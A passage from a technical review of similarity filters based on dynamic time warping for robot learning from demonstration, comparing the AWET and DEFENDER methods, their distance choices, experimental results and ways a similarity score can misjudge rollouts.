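For the entry in the fourth row under "Demo 2", the local distance is $|1-2|=1$. The neighbours above, to the left and diagonally above-left are 1, 0 and 0. The smallest is 0, so the entry is $1+0=1$. The final step matches exactly, so the total distance stays at 1. All of it comes from the missing position 2, and a longer stall at position 1 would not increase it.

A rollout in the opposite direction, 0, −1, −2, −3, scores 12, the sum of its local distances along the diagonal (0, 2, 4 and 6). Any detour from the diagonal adds mismatched pairs without avoiding the large distances.

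Each entry takes a fixed amount of work, so the running time is proportional to $MN$, the product of the two lengths. Comparing a 200-step rollout with one 200-step demonstration requires 40,000 entries, and comparing it with 100 such demonstrations requires four million. A filter can spread this work over the attempt, because each new rollout step adds one row, and computing that row requires only the row above it. For longer recordings, *Stochastic Trajectory Optimization for Robotic Skill Acquisition From a Suboptimal Demonstration* (2024) suggests FastDTW, an approximation that aligns coarse versions of the sequences, then refines the result.

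DTW can also serve as a training loss, but the minimum in its recurrence switches abruptly from one neighbour to another. *SURE* (2026) therefore uses soft-DTW, which replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through the table. A filter needs only the distance value, so it can use the ordinary minimum.

### Choices the formula leaves open

The DTW recurrence works with any local distance, so two reported "DTW distances" may measure quite different things. *Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration Using Advantage Weighting and Early Termination* (Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl, 2022) describes a DTW filter in detail but does not specify which variables enter the distance or how they are scaled, so anyone who reimplements the filter has to choose both.

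A common choice is to compare the position of the robot's gripper in three dimensions. This leaves out the block, so an arm that makes the right movement beside the block would score well. Adding the block's position corrects this but brings in differences that may be irrelevant, such as where the block started. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the starting position from each gripper path, so that only the shape and direction of the movement count. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to discard rollouts that nearly duplicate ones already selected. If the same measure were used as a filter for the pushing task, a push parallel to the demonstrated one but ten centimetres to its left would have a distance of 0 from the demonstration, even though it would miss the target.

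Aligning trajectories by position can also go wrong when the goal varies. *Gaussian-Process-based Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2020) gives the example of a robot that places objects on shelves at different heights. Halfway to the high shelf, the gripper is close to where a demonstration for the low shelf ends, so DTW can match the middle of one movement with the end of the other. Measuring positions relative to the target shelf would reduce this problem.

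The measured distance between two states depends on the units of their variables. Suppose a state contains the block's position in metres and a joint's velocity in radians per second. A position error of 5 centimetres contributes 0.05, and a velocity error of 0.5 radians per second contributes ten times as much, although the position error may well decide whether the push succeeds. Chen and colleagues rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1. If the block's position spans 0.4 metres and the joint's velocity spans 2 radians per second, the two errors become 0.125 and 0.25. Rescaling also magnifies errors in variables that hardly change. If the gripper's height varies by only 2 millimetres in the data, an error of 1 millimetre counts as 0.5, more than either of the others.

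A similarity measure can compare states alone or states with actions. The hesitating rollout scores 0 because it passes through the demonstrated positions. If the distance included velocities, an arm that followed the same path at half speed would have a mismatch at nearly every step, and waiting could not remove it. Yeh and colleagues compare states alone because their learner cannot reproduce the expert's actions. In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022), a person carries the robot through the movement by hand, so the recordings contain the motion of its body but no motor commands to compare. *SURE* starts from actions, but adds these small movements up over time into a path before comparing them. It leaves out the gripper's opening and closing and averages the squared error over the remaining dimensions. A filter for a grasping task would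 probably need to include the gripper, because an arm could follow the expert's path perfectly without ever closing its fingers.

**Length.** The raw distance is a sum, so an error of one centimetre at every step gives 50 over 50 steps and 200 over 200. Chen and colleagues divide by the length of the longer sequence and convert the result into a similarity:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{1}{1+D(M,N)/\max(M,N)}$$

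The stalling rollout's distance of 1 over five steps gives $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. Rajaprakash and colleagues divide by the number of matched pairs. Sakoe and Chiba count the local distance twice after a diagonal move and once after any other, so the weights in every alignment add up to $M+N$, and dividing by that total never changes which alignment is best. All these averages can hide a short, serious error. A 200-step rollout that is 20 centimetres off for ten steps and matches exactly otherwise has an average mismatch of one centimetre, the same as a rollout that is always one centimetre off.

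A threshold on an averaged distance still has to be set relative to some scale. *Learning Representative Trajectories of Dynamical Systems via Domain-Adaptive Imitation* (2023) divides the distance by a "diameter", the DTW distance between two trajectories that mark the boundaries of the task, and accepts any trajectory whose distance is at most 10% of the diameter. This adapts the threshold to the task, but someone has to choose the boundary trajectories.

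**Limits on warping.** If one sequence can wait at a step indefinitely while the other advances, some bad rollouts look good. One remedy is a band that allows step $i$ to match step $j$ only if $|i-j|\le w$. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives two reasons for the band: it rules out extreme distortions, and it cuts the running time from order $MN$ to order $w\min\{M,N\}$. With $w=10$, two sequences of 200 steps need about 4,100 table entries instead of 40,000. But $w$ must be at least the difference in length between the sequences, or no alignment can reach the final corner of the table.

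Sakoe and Chiba's other limit is a *slope constraint*. In the version that worked best for them, after an alignment holds one sequence in place for a step, it must advance both together before it can hold that sequence again. Ordinary DTW gives a distance of 1 for a longer stall (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3) and 0 for a steady push at half speed (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3). With the slope constraint, and with every matched pair counted once, the distance for the stall rises to 3 while the distance for the steady push stays at 0. In the speech experiments, the constraint made no difference to the recognition of ten Japanese digits but a marked difference for 50 place names, which included similar pairs such as Chiba and Shiga. Filtering robot rollouts is probably closer to the harder place-name task, since many failed pushes resemble successful ones for most of their length.

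**Unfinished rollouts.** The endpoint rule assumes that both sequences are complete. After three steps, the hesitating rollout is 0, 0, 1. Its distance to the whole demonstration is 3, the last entry in the third row of the first table, even though nothing has gone wrong. Its distance to the first three steps of the demonstration is 1. Taking the lowest entry in the row instead gives 0, because the rollout can then end at whichever demonstrated step matches it best. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) uses this last rule to compute a penalty at each step of a simulated animal's movement. The rule works for a filter that has to decide before the rollout ends, but it also gives a distance of 0 to a block that never leaves position 0.

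When there are several demonstrations, Mohtasib and colleagues use the rollout's minimum distance to any of them. The mean distance can be the same for a good rollout and a bad one. Suppose half the demonstrations steer the block around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the DTW distance between the two routes is 40. A rollout that copies the left route exactly is 0 from the left demonstrations and 40 from the right ones, so its mean distance is 20. A rollout that goes straight into the obstacle might be 20 from both, which gives the same mean. The minimum distinguishes the two rollouts because it is 0 for the first and 20 for the second.

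The minimum also has a weakness. Adding demonstrations can lower it but never raise it, so one poor recording is enough to admit every rollout that resembles it. Chen and colleagues encountered a related problem with a reward based partly on a rollout's highest similarity to any trajectory in a reference pool. Their pool held the policy's most confident rollouts rather than expert recordings. On a set of long simulated manipulation tasks, the final success rate was 93.4% with three references per task, 95.3% with five and 91.4% with ten. They attribute the drop at ten to old, weaker rollouts that stayed in the larger pool.

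### Alternatives to DTW

*Optimal transport* treats each trajectory as a pile of sand, spread equally over its steps, and finds the cheapest way to move one pile onto the other. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, give the objective that recent imitation methods use:

$$\mu^*=\arg\min_{\mu}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c(i,j)\,\mu_{ij}-\varepsilon H(\mu),\qquad \sum_j\mu_{ij}=\frac1M,\quad \sum_i\mu_{ij}=\frac1N,\quad \mu_{ij}\ge 0$$

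$\mu_{ij}$ is the amount of sand that moves between rollout step $i$ and demonstration step $j$. The entropy $H(\mu)$ is larger when the sand spreads over more pairs, and $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the objective favours such spreading. The distance is the sum of $c(i,j)\,\mu^*_{ij}$. The constraints do not depend on the order of the steps, so a rollout that visits the demonstrated states backwards gets a perfect score when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Pauses do worsen the score, because each step carries a fixed share of the sand, and the hesitating rollout scores 0.30. A variant called TemporalOT takes some account of order by counting only pairs of steps at nearly the same time, but it relies on the rollout and the demonstration keeping roughly the same pace.

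The *distance to the nearest demonstrated state* drops the matching altogether. For a state $s$ and the set $\mathcal{S}_E$ of all states in the demonstrations, it is

$$d_{\mathrm{NN}}(s)=\min_{s'\in\mathcal{S}_E}\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Averaging this measure over a rollout scores the whole attempt, and taking the maximum scores its worst moment. The measure is convenient for stopping an arm midway because it can be computed for each state as it arrives, without assuming how the attempt will end. It measures departure from the expert's states quite directly, but the stalling rollout scores 0 because its positions, 0, 1 and 3, all appear in the demonstration.

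The table shows how the four measures differ on the same rollouts. The step-by-step total covers the first four steps, optimal transport uses $\varepsilon = 0$, and the nearest-state distance is averaged over the rollout.

| Rollout | Step by step | DTW | Optimal transport | Nearest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitates: 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Stalls: 0, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
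| Opposite direction: 0, −1, −2, −3 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Backwards: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The columns use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column. Only DTW gives the hesitating push a perfect score and every other rollout a worse one, but four toy examples are too few to rule out failures elsewhere.

*Learned features* change what the local distance compares, and any of these measures can be applied to them. They are most useful when the robot has only camera images, since the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images depends on lighting and background as much as on the block. Huey and colleagues pass each video frame through an existing image network and compare the resulting vectors. Distances then depend on what that network learned to distinguish, and thresholds are no longer in centimetres. The learned failure detectors discussed later replace the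 distance itself. Ordinary DTW requires both sequences to use the same variables. *Aligning Time Series on Incomparable Spaces* (2020) introduces a variant, GDTW, that compares distances within each sequence, so it can align an expert's images with a learner's coordinates. However, GDTW ignores rotations and reflections, so the push in the opposite direction, a mirror image of the demonstration, would count as a perfect match.

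## How do filters based on dynamic time warping work, and did they help?

Two early methods use DTW to stop rollouts during training. AWET ("advantage weighting with early termination"), which Mohtasib and colleagues released in July 2022, stops a rollout that is too far from every demonstration and discards its data, so the learner trains only on rollouts that resemble the expert's. *DEFENDER* (Correia and Alexandre, 2023) is meant to prevent crashes during training. It compares each rollout with recordings of both safe and failed ones, and stops the rollout once it looks more like the failures.

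Both filters helped on some simulated tasks. AWET's average success rate was 93.25% with its early-stopping filter and 77.3% without it, and DEFENDER cut a hopping robot's crash rate from 64% to 11%. But AWET's filter made almost no difference on the two easier of its four tasks, and the DEFENDER setting that reduced the hopping robot's crashes made another machine crash more often.

Robotics researchers were already cutting attempts short before AWET. *DeepMimic*, a 2018 method for teaching simulated characters to reproduce recorded movements, used stopping conditions that its designers wrote for each task. AWET takes its limit from the demonstrations, so nobody has to define in advance when an attempt is hopeless.

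### AWET before practice begins

AWET starts with an offline stage that trains the critics and then the policy. Because each demonstration is complete, AWET can add up the discounted rewards that actually followed each action. For example, if a step earned −0.2, the next step −0.1 and the rest nothing, AWET's discount factor of 0.98 gives the first action a value of $-0.2+0.98\times(-0.1)=-0.298$. Two critics learn to predict these values. Since no target depends on another estimate, errors cannot spread from step to step as they can in ordinary critic training.

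The policy then learns to do two things at once. It should choose actions that the critics value highly, and it should copy the expert. The training loss combines the two:

$$L=-(1-C)\,\bar{Q}+C\,L_{\mathrm{BC}}$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is the average value of the policy's actions in the demonstrated states, computed from the lower of the two critics' estimates, and $L_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the squared cloning error. With $C=1$ this is pure behaviour cloning, and a smaller $C$ gives the policy more room to improve on the expert. A small penalty on large network weights limits overfitting to the demonstrations.

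### The threshold and the half-way check

To set the limit for practice, AWET measures how much the demonstrations differ from one another. With $M$ demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_M$, the threshold is the mean DTW distance over all pairs:

$$S=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{DTW}(\tau_i,\tau_j)$$

100 demonstrations give 4,950 pairs, which the computer needs to compare only once. A reimplementation should use this definition, which matches the paper's text, because the printed formula has slightly wrong index limits. They leave out the last demonstration and count some zeros instead. As printed, the formula would lower the threshold by about 2% with 100 demonstrations and by about 10% with 20.

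The filter checks each rollout half-way through, which was after 25 of 50 steps in the experiments. It measures the rollout's distance to every demonstration and takes the minimum. If the minimum exceeds the threshold $S$, the rollout stops and none of its steps enter the replay buffer. Otherwise the rollout continues and its data go into the buffer.

Suppose there are three demonstrations whose pairwise distances are 4, 6 and 8, and the threshold is 6. A rollout at distances 5, 9 and 11 from the demonstrations continues, because the nearest is 5 away. A rollout at distances 7, 8 and 12 stops, because the nearest is 7 away. Its mean distance is only slightly higher than the first rollout's (9 instead of 8.3).

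This rule is fairly lenient because it compares the distance to the nearest demonstration with the average gap between demonstrations. The three demonstrations in the example have nearest neighbours at distances 4, 4 and 6, so each would pass if it were a rollout. The threshold also loosens when the demonstrations vary more.

The paper does not specify whether the check happens once, at the half-way point, or at every step from then on. If it happens once, a rollout that goes wrong in its second half still enters the buffer in full. The pseudocode also compares the unfinished rollout with complete demonstrations, so even a perfect first half can have a large distance, for the reason given in the previous section. Implementations that differ on these points could reject quite different rollouts.

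The half-way check offers little physical protection. If the arm knocks the block off the table at step 10, nothing stops it until step 25. The filter mainly affects the training data. Unusually, a discarded rollout carries no penalty, so the critic doesn't learn a low value for the actions that made the rollout fail, and the policy may well repeat them. The policy changes only through updates on the demonstrations and the rollouts that passed. If every early rollout failed the check, the learner would have only expert data to train on.

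### AWET's other ties to the expert

Early stopping is one of several parts of AWET that keep the policy near the demonstrations. During practice, each update draws one batch of steps from the demonstrations and another from the accepted rollouts. The cloning loss stays on for the expert batch. The critic continues to fit the expert's true returns as well as its own estimates for the rollouts, and its loss is

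$$L_{\text{critic}}=A\,\mathrm{clip}(L_{\text{rollouts}})+(1-A)\,L_{\text{expert}}$$

The weight $A$ is the "advantage weighting" in the method's name. If $\bar{Q}_A$ is the critic's average value for the learner's actions and $\bar{Q}_E$ its average for the expert's, then

$$A=\frac{\bar{Q}_A}{\bar{Q}_A+\bar{Q}_E}$$

With averages of 30 for the learner and 60 for the expert, $A$ is one third, so the expert's data get more weight. As the learner improves, the weight shifts towards its own rollouts. This works only if the values are positive. With averages of −60 for the learner and −30 for the expert, $A$ is two thirds, so the learner's data get more weight even though it performs worse. Mohtasib and colleagues assume only that all values have the same sign, and the returns they report are negative on all four tasks. They also normalise the rewards, which may have made the values positive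 during training, but anyone reusing the formula should check that they are.

The clipping limits the rollout loss to 0.5, which is meant to stop the critic from changing too much at once. Above that limit, the loss is constant and has no gradient, so the rollouts in that batch do not change the critic. In effect, clipping is another filter, but it removes batches with high loss rather than rollouts that look unfamiliar.

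Mohtasib and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on the Pusher task, in which a seven-jointed arm pushes an object to a target. The full method succeeded 85% of the time. The success rate fell to 70.2% without clipping, 70.8% without advantage weighting, and 64.2% without early stopping. Early stopping therefore mattered most of the three on this task. But the policy trained without it still had the cloning loss and the expert targets, so the filter probably added less than it would to a learner with neither.

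### What the AWET experiments found

The experiments used four simulated tasks. Pendulum requires a single joint to swing a rod upright, Reacher and Fetch require an arm to move its tip to a target, and Pusher requires an arm to push an object to a target. A trained policy supplied 100 successful demonstrations per task, each 50 steps long. After 1,000 offline updates, the learner practised for 2,000 attempts, or 100,000 steps. The simulator, which has access to the exact distance between the arm and its target, supplied dense rewards. Mohtasib and colleagues repeated each test ten times.

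They tested early stopping and advantage weighting both together and separately, which allows a more informative comparison than the average alone:

| Success rate | Neither | Early stopping only | Weighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Reacher | 99.0% | 96.9% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Pusher | 45.0% | 72.1% | 64.2% | 85% |
| Fetch | 48.0% | 61.2% | 47.8% | 88% |
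| Average | 72.9% | 82.5% | 77.3% | 93.25% |

The filter's benefit comes almost entirely from Pusher and Fetch. Pendulum and Reacher were nearly solved without it. On Pendulum, the success rate was already 100%, but the average return improved slightly, from −143.5 to −130.8, when the learner had both parts. On Reacher, early stopping alone was associated with a slightly lower success rate.

On Pusher, the filter added 27 percentage points without advantage weighting and 21 with it, so its benefit does not seem to depend on the weighting. On Fetch, the filter added 13 points without the weighting and 40 with it, while the weighting alone added nothing. Mohtasib and colleagues do not explain why the combination works so much better on this task. One possibility is that the weighting makes the critic rely more on rollouts as the learner improves, which helps only if the filter has already removed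 the bad ones.

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the main differences. On Fetch, the success rates were 88% ± 11% with the filter and 47.8% ± 30.5% without it. If these ranges are standard deviations across the ten runs, the 40-point gap is nearly four times its standard error, and the gap on Pusher is more than five times its standard error. The 13-point gain on Fetch without advantage weighting is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

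The filter also accounts for AWET's lead over its strongest competitor, AWAC, which trains the policy to favour actions the critic rates as better than average. AWAC reached 71.6% on Pusher and 65.6% on Fetch from the same demonstrations, and AWET without early stopping scored lower on both tasks. DAPG, which combines reinforcement learning with a cloning loss, reached 51.4% on Pusher and 66.8% on Fetch.

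It is less clear why the filter helped. Mohtasib and colleagues argue that rollouts unlike the demonstrations carry less information and can mislead the learner. They do not report how many rollouts the filter removed, or how many of those would have succeeded. They also did not try discarding the same number of rollouts at random, or those with the lowest rewards. If a reward-based filter worked equally well, similarity to the expert would not be what mattered. Such a filter would have been easy to build, because the rewards in these tasks indicate progress at every step.

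The practice budget raises a similar problem. A rollout stopped at step 25 uses half as many steps as a complete one, and the paper does not specify whether stopped rollouts count towards the 2,000 attempts. If they did not, the learner with the filter had more attempts than the learner without it.

Mohtasib and colleagues also trained the full AWET method on Pusher with fewer demonstrations. The success rate was 50.7% with 20 demonstrations, 64.3% with 40, 68.1% with 60, 69.6% with 80 and 85% with 100. This result does not isolate the filter, because the smaller sets also affected the cloning loss and the critic. It suggests that AWET is less suitable for a laboratory with only 20 human recordings. The paper does not explain why the success rate rose so much between 80 and 100 demonstrations after rising so little between 60 and 80. Perhaps the other settings suited 100 demonstrations best.

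AWET added about 600 seconds of computing time over 2,000 practice attempts, plus 150 seconds for the offline stage. On Pusher, practice took 490 seconds with TD3 alone, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm that AWET builds on, and 1,181 seconds with AWET. These times cover every part of the method. For the filter alone, comparing a 25-step rollout with 100 complete demonstrations requires 125,000 DTW table entries, or 250 million over 2,000 attempts if each attempt is checked once.

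Mohtasib and colleagues point out that TD3 without AWET needed 75,000 attempts and about 12 hours to match the success rate that AWET reached on Fetch after 33 minutes of practice. However, TD3 had no demonstrations in this comparison. The other methods that used demonstrations also did far better than TD3, so most of the difference may come simply from having expert data.

AWET also worked with two other algorithms in place of TD3, reaching 82% and 80% on Pusher and 84% and 80% on Fetch. Mohtasib and colleagues did not repeat these tests without the filter, so the results show that AWET as a whole works with other algorithms, but not whether the filter helped.

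### How DEFENDER blocks an action

DEFENDER does not pretrain the policy on demonstrations. The learner starts with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and the recordings serve only to judge its attempts. There are two groups of them. Unsafe recordings ended when the machine reached a dangerous state, such as a fall. Safe recordings avoided such states, but they need not show good performance. At each step of practice, the method works as follows:

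1. The policy proposes an action in the current state.
2. The computer adds the state to its record of the attempt. In another version, it adds both the state and the proposed action.
3. It measures the DTW distance from this record to every safe and every unsafe recording, and reduces the distances for each group to one number.
4. If the number for the safe group is lower, the machine carries out the action and practice continues.
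5. Otherwise the machine does not carry it out, and the attempt ends. The replay buffer receives the blocked action with the lowest reward that the task can give.

The low reward discourages the policy from proposing the same action again. The buffer entry also needs a next state, but the machine never moved, so a small neural network, trained during practice on the real transitions, predicts the state the action would have led to. The pseudocode also marks the attempt as finished. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) found in another setting that this choice alone can make a policy avoid being stopped, even if it then succeeds less often.

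In the version that records only states, the proposed action does not affect the filter's decision. Suppose a balancing machine has begun to tilt in the same way as in a recorded failure. The filter compares only the tilt, so it blocks a correcting action as well as a harmful one, and either action enters the buffer with the lowest reward. Recording actions as well avoids this in principle, because two actions proposed in the same state can then have different distances.

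DEFENDER compares an attempt's distances from the safe and unsafe groups instead of using a fixed threshold. If an attempt is 1,000 away from the safe group and 1,001 from the unsafe group, it continues, although it resembles neither. AWET would probably stop it. DEFENDER is therefore more tolerant of new behaviour, but it may miss a danger that is absent from the unsafe recordings.

### Choosing among 576 filters

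Correia and Alexandre considered 24 ways to measure an attempt's distance to a group. The comparison had eight options. It could use the complete demonstration, only its last part (cut to the length of the attempt so far), or a window of 5 or 10 steps from the attempt, the demonstration or both. The group's distance could then be the minimum, maximum or mean of the individual distances. Since the safe and unsafe groups can use different methods, there are $24^2=576$ combinations.

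Using the mean distance instead of the minimum can reverse the filter's decision. For example, an attempt might be at distances 4, 6 and 20 from three safe recordings, and 8, 9 and 10 from three unsafe ones. With the minimum, the safe group scores 4 and the unsafe group 8, so the attempt continues. With the mean, the scores are 10 and 9, so the filter blocks the next action because one safe recording is very different from the attempt.

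To choose among 576 filters, Correia and Alexandre trained a learner without any filter on three tasks, saved its attempts, and worked out where each filter would have stopped them. A filter's score was the average share of an attempt that it allowed, multiplied by the share of attempts that ended without a crash. A filter that let attempts run for 80% of their length on average, with 90% of them ending without a crash, would score 0.72. One that stopped every attempt after 10% of its length would prevent nearly all crashes but score only about 0.1. They averaged each filter's score over the three tasks and kept the best five for records of states and the best five for records of states and actions.

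This procedure requires a complete practice run without the filter, with all the crashes that the filter is supposed to prevent. That is a serious drawback on a real machine, though not in simulation, where crashes do no damage. The ranking also used the same three tasks as the later experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how well the chosen filters would do on a new task.

The score was unreliable even on these tasks. Two of the five best-scoring filters for states almost completely prevented the hopping robot from learning. Replaying saved attempts could not reveal this, because those attempts came from a learner that had been free to improve. An active filter changes what the learner experiences and therefore what it attempts next. If it stops an untrained learner within the first few steps, the learner never progresses to the skilled attempts found in the saved data.

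### What the DEFENDER experiments found

The three tasks were the hopping robot Hopper, the walking robot Walker2d and a double pendulum, in which a sliding cart balances two rods joined end to end. Attempts lasted up to 1,000 steps, ending early if the machine reached an unsafe state. Correia and Alexandre tested the filters with two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3. They gave each learner 50 safe and 50 unsafe recordings and 5,000 practice attempts, and ran each experiment three times.

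The table gives the return and crash rate for filters based on states. "Mean" and "Minimum" use the same windows, 5 steps for the safe demonstrations and 10 for the unsafe ones, and differ only in how they combine the distances. Correia and Alexandre label the mean version "MeanDemo".

| | Hopper | Double pendulum | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no filter | 3,474; 64% | 9,359; 14% | 3,326; 40% |
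| SAC, mean | 3,600; 11% | 9,357; 22% | 4,281; 13% |
| SAC, minimum | 50; 3% | 9,357; 1% | 4,149; 3% |
| TD3, no filter | 2,561; 93% | 9,355; 47% | 4,783; 35% |
| TD3, mean | 3,821; 15% | 9,351; 58% | 5,263; 18% |
| TD3, minimum | 49; 8% | 9,353; 2% | 4,978; 6% |

With SAC, the mean filter reduced Hopper's crash rate from 64% to 11%, or from about 3,200 crashes to 550 over 5,000 attempts. Walker2d also crashed less and got a higher return. But the double pendulum's crash rate rose from 14% to 22%, or about 400 extra crashes, while its return hardly changed. The same thing happened with TD3.

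The minimum filter had nearly the opposite pattern. It worked very well on Walker2d and on the double pendulum, where only 1% of attempts crashed with SAC. On Hopper it cut the crash rate to 3%, but the return fell from 3,474 to 50 because the robot barely got to practise. A related filter, which used the minimum and 10-step windows for both groups, reduced Hopper's return to 1 with no crashes. A stopped attempt does not count as a crash, so a filter that stops every attempt immediately has a crash rate of zero.

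None of the ten filters both reduced crashes and allowed learning on all three tasks. Correia and Alexandre acknowledge that choosing a good filter may take some trial and error, which limits their claim that the method works for any task. The method needs no hand-written safety rules, but an engineer still has to choose a filter, and a bad choice can increase crashes or prevent learning. The engineer would discover these effects only after practice had begun.

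The higher returns are harder to interpret than the crash rates. On Hopper, TD3 earned 2,561 without a filter, with a spread of about 1,300 across three runs, so the improvement to 3,821 could be partly due to one bad run. The drop in TD3's crash rate from 93% to 15% is much too large for one bad run to explain. On Walker2d, SAC's gain from 3,326 to 4,281 is also large compared with the spread of about 250. The low reward for blocked actions may have taught the policy to stay upright, or the filter may have kept poor data out of the buffer. Correia and Alexandre did not test the blocking, the penalty and the predicted states separately. They also do not say whether the filter was still active when they measured the returns, which matters for a policy that will eventually run without it.

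They conclude that recording only states leads to far fewer crashes than recording states and actions, but their results give this little support. Only two filters appear in both sets of results, which allows 12 comparisons across the tasks and algorithms. Recording only states gave a lower crash rate in seven, an equal one in three and a higher one in two, and the difference was never more than four percentage points. The large differences come from comparing different filters. The same is true of computing time. One filter that included actions took 33 times as long as unfiltered TD3 on Walker2d, but the two filters in both sets took at most 6% longer when they included actions. The mean filter in the table took between 1.4 and 1.6 times as long as unfiltered SAC.

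DEFENDER seems to need fewer demonstrations than AWET. With 10 demonstrations instead of 50, the mean filter's crash rate with SAC rose from 11% to 16% on Hopper and from 13% to 14% on Walker2d. It stayed at 22% on the double pendulum, so the extra demonstrations did not reduce crashes there. The comparison with AWET is loose because AWET trains its policy and critic on the demonstrations, whereas DEFENDER uses them only for the filter.

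### Two designs side by side

| | AWET | DEFENDER |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Successful demonstrations | Safe and unsafe attempts |
| Training on the recordings | Cloning loss and critic targets | None |
| Time of the check | Half-way through a rollout | Before every action |
| Reason to stop | Nearest demonstration is further away than demonstrations are from each other on average | Attempt is at least as close to the unsafe group as to the safe group |
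| Data from a stopped rollout | Discards everything | Keeps earlier steps and gives the blocked action the lowest reward |
| Main benefit | Higher success on two of four tasks | Fewer crashes on two of three tasks with the mean filter |
| Runs per setting | 10 | 3 |

AWET is the more relevant test of training drift because its learner starts with a policy trained on the demonstrations and could lose that behaviour during online training. Its ablation gives reasonably good evidence that stopping and discarding unfamiliar rollouts can help on moderately difficult tasks. But success rates are only an indirect sign of drift. Mohtasib and colleagues did not measure how far the policy's actions moved from the expert's, with or without the filter, so the link between less drift and more success is an assumption.

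DEFENDER's learner has no prior policy to drift away from. The experiments show that comparing its behaviour with recorded failures can reveal a coming crash early enough to prevent it, at least in some simulated machines. The way the filter combines distances also matters greatly. Switching from the mean to the minimum, with everything else the same, changed whether a hopping robot learned.

All of these results come from simulations with exact state information. AWET's demonstrations came from a trained policy, and DEFENDER's recordings came from a SAC learner during its training. Human demonstrations would probably vary more, and noise in a real robot's sensors would add to every distance. Simulated crashes also do no damage, whereas a physical robot would have to fail 50 times to provide DEFENDER's unsafe recordings.

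### Later uses of the idea

No one appears to have independently replicated either filter. The DEFENDER conference paper of October 2023 has the same results as the May 2023 preprint. Correia's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Robustness of Demonstration Learning* (2025), includes the method and results without new tests, and repeats the warning that a filter may be "overly protective". Later work has mostly kept the DTW distance but dropped the hard stop.

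*Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (2024) uses the distance between a rollout and the demonstrations as a training loss. A rollout that strays is therefore used to correct the policy, whereas AWET would discard it and learn nothing. Averaging this loss over demonstrations causes the same problem as the mean distances in the previous section, because even a perfect copy of one demonstration has a loss above zero. DEFENDER's mean filter also has this weakness.

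Chen and colleagues, who used a reward based partly on DTW similarity to reference trajectories, found indirect evidence against abrupt rules. When they gave the expert reference a fixed weight of one half, or switched it fully on or off, the policy collapsed within 100 rounds of training. When they adjusted the weight gradually, the success rate reached 92.6%. They attribute the collapse to sudden changes in the gradient, which explains the failure of switching better than that of a fixed weight. They tested how to combine rewards rather than when to stop a rollout, so their results do not settle whether AWET would do better with a gradual penalty.

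Rajaprakash and colleagues use their threshold for the opposite purpose, removing near-duplicates so that they have varied examples for training a failure detector. They keep successes and failures in separate pools, so a failed rollout can stay even if it closely resembles a successful one. AWET's filter, by contrast, ignores whether a rollout succeeded and treats a failure that resembles the expert's behaviour as useful practice.

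*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering* (Fiorino, 2026) also filters actions during training, but replaces the distance with a Transformer, a neural network designed for sequences. The network learns from safe expert sequences which actions are consistent with safe behaviour, and restricts the learner to those. The learner can therefore continue an attempt that DEFENDER would end. In a small grid world without randomness, the filter eliminated unsafe actions during training. In a simulation of blood sugar control for type 1 diabetes, where the same dose can have different effects, it reduced the number of unsafe states but did not eliminate them.

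## When does a similarity score give the wrong verdict?

A similarity filter makes a *false acceptance* when it keeps a harmful or useless rollout, and a *false rejection* when it removes one that would have helped the learner. DEFENDER's crash rates measure one kind of false acceptance, since each crash under a filter was a dangerous rollout that the filter failed to stop. AWET has no equivalent measure. Neither method's experiments included a count of false rejections, which are hard to measure because nobody sees how a stopped rollout would have ended. Most of the other measured evidence comes from methods that use similarity as a reward or as a rule for choosing training data, rather than to filter rollouts. The threshold examples are calculated from AWET's published rule and are not experimental results.

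### False acceptance: stalling and reversed order

In the earlier comparison of four measures on toy rollouts, only DTW gave the hesitating push a perfect score and every other rollout a worse one. That result depended partly on the rollout and the demonstration moving at a similar pace.

Suppose the expert moves fast, or the camera records few frames, so that the recorded positions are 0, 2 and 6. The learner can move only one unit per step. A rollout that finishes the push (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) has some mismatch at every position between two recorded ones, and its DTW distance is 5. A rollout that stops at the second recorded position (0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) also has a distance of 5, because it adds 1 on the way there and 4 at the end, where its last step has to match position 6. If the recorded positions were 0, 2 and 8, the stalled rollout would score better, with a distance of 7 against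 10 for the one that finishes.

Huey and colleagues constructed a counterexample on a grid in which DTW rewards two rollouts equally, although one gets stuck at the second frame of the demonstration and the other progresses steadily through every frame. DTW does not penalize waiting at a recorded position, and it counts the unreached part of the demonstration only once, at the end.

When the distance serves as a reward, that final penalty may have little effect on the learner. Huey and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 on their robot-arm tasks, which shrinks a penalty 50 steps ahead to about 0.5% of its size. In one of their training runs, the arm got stuck partway through pulling a lever.

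Optimal transport ignores order, as the backwards push showed earlier. In Huey and colleagues' counterexample, a learner that travels anticlockwise around the grid gets the same reward as one that follows the clockwise demonstration. This would matter for an assembly robot, which has to fit parts in the right order.

### Counting subgoals in order

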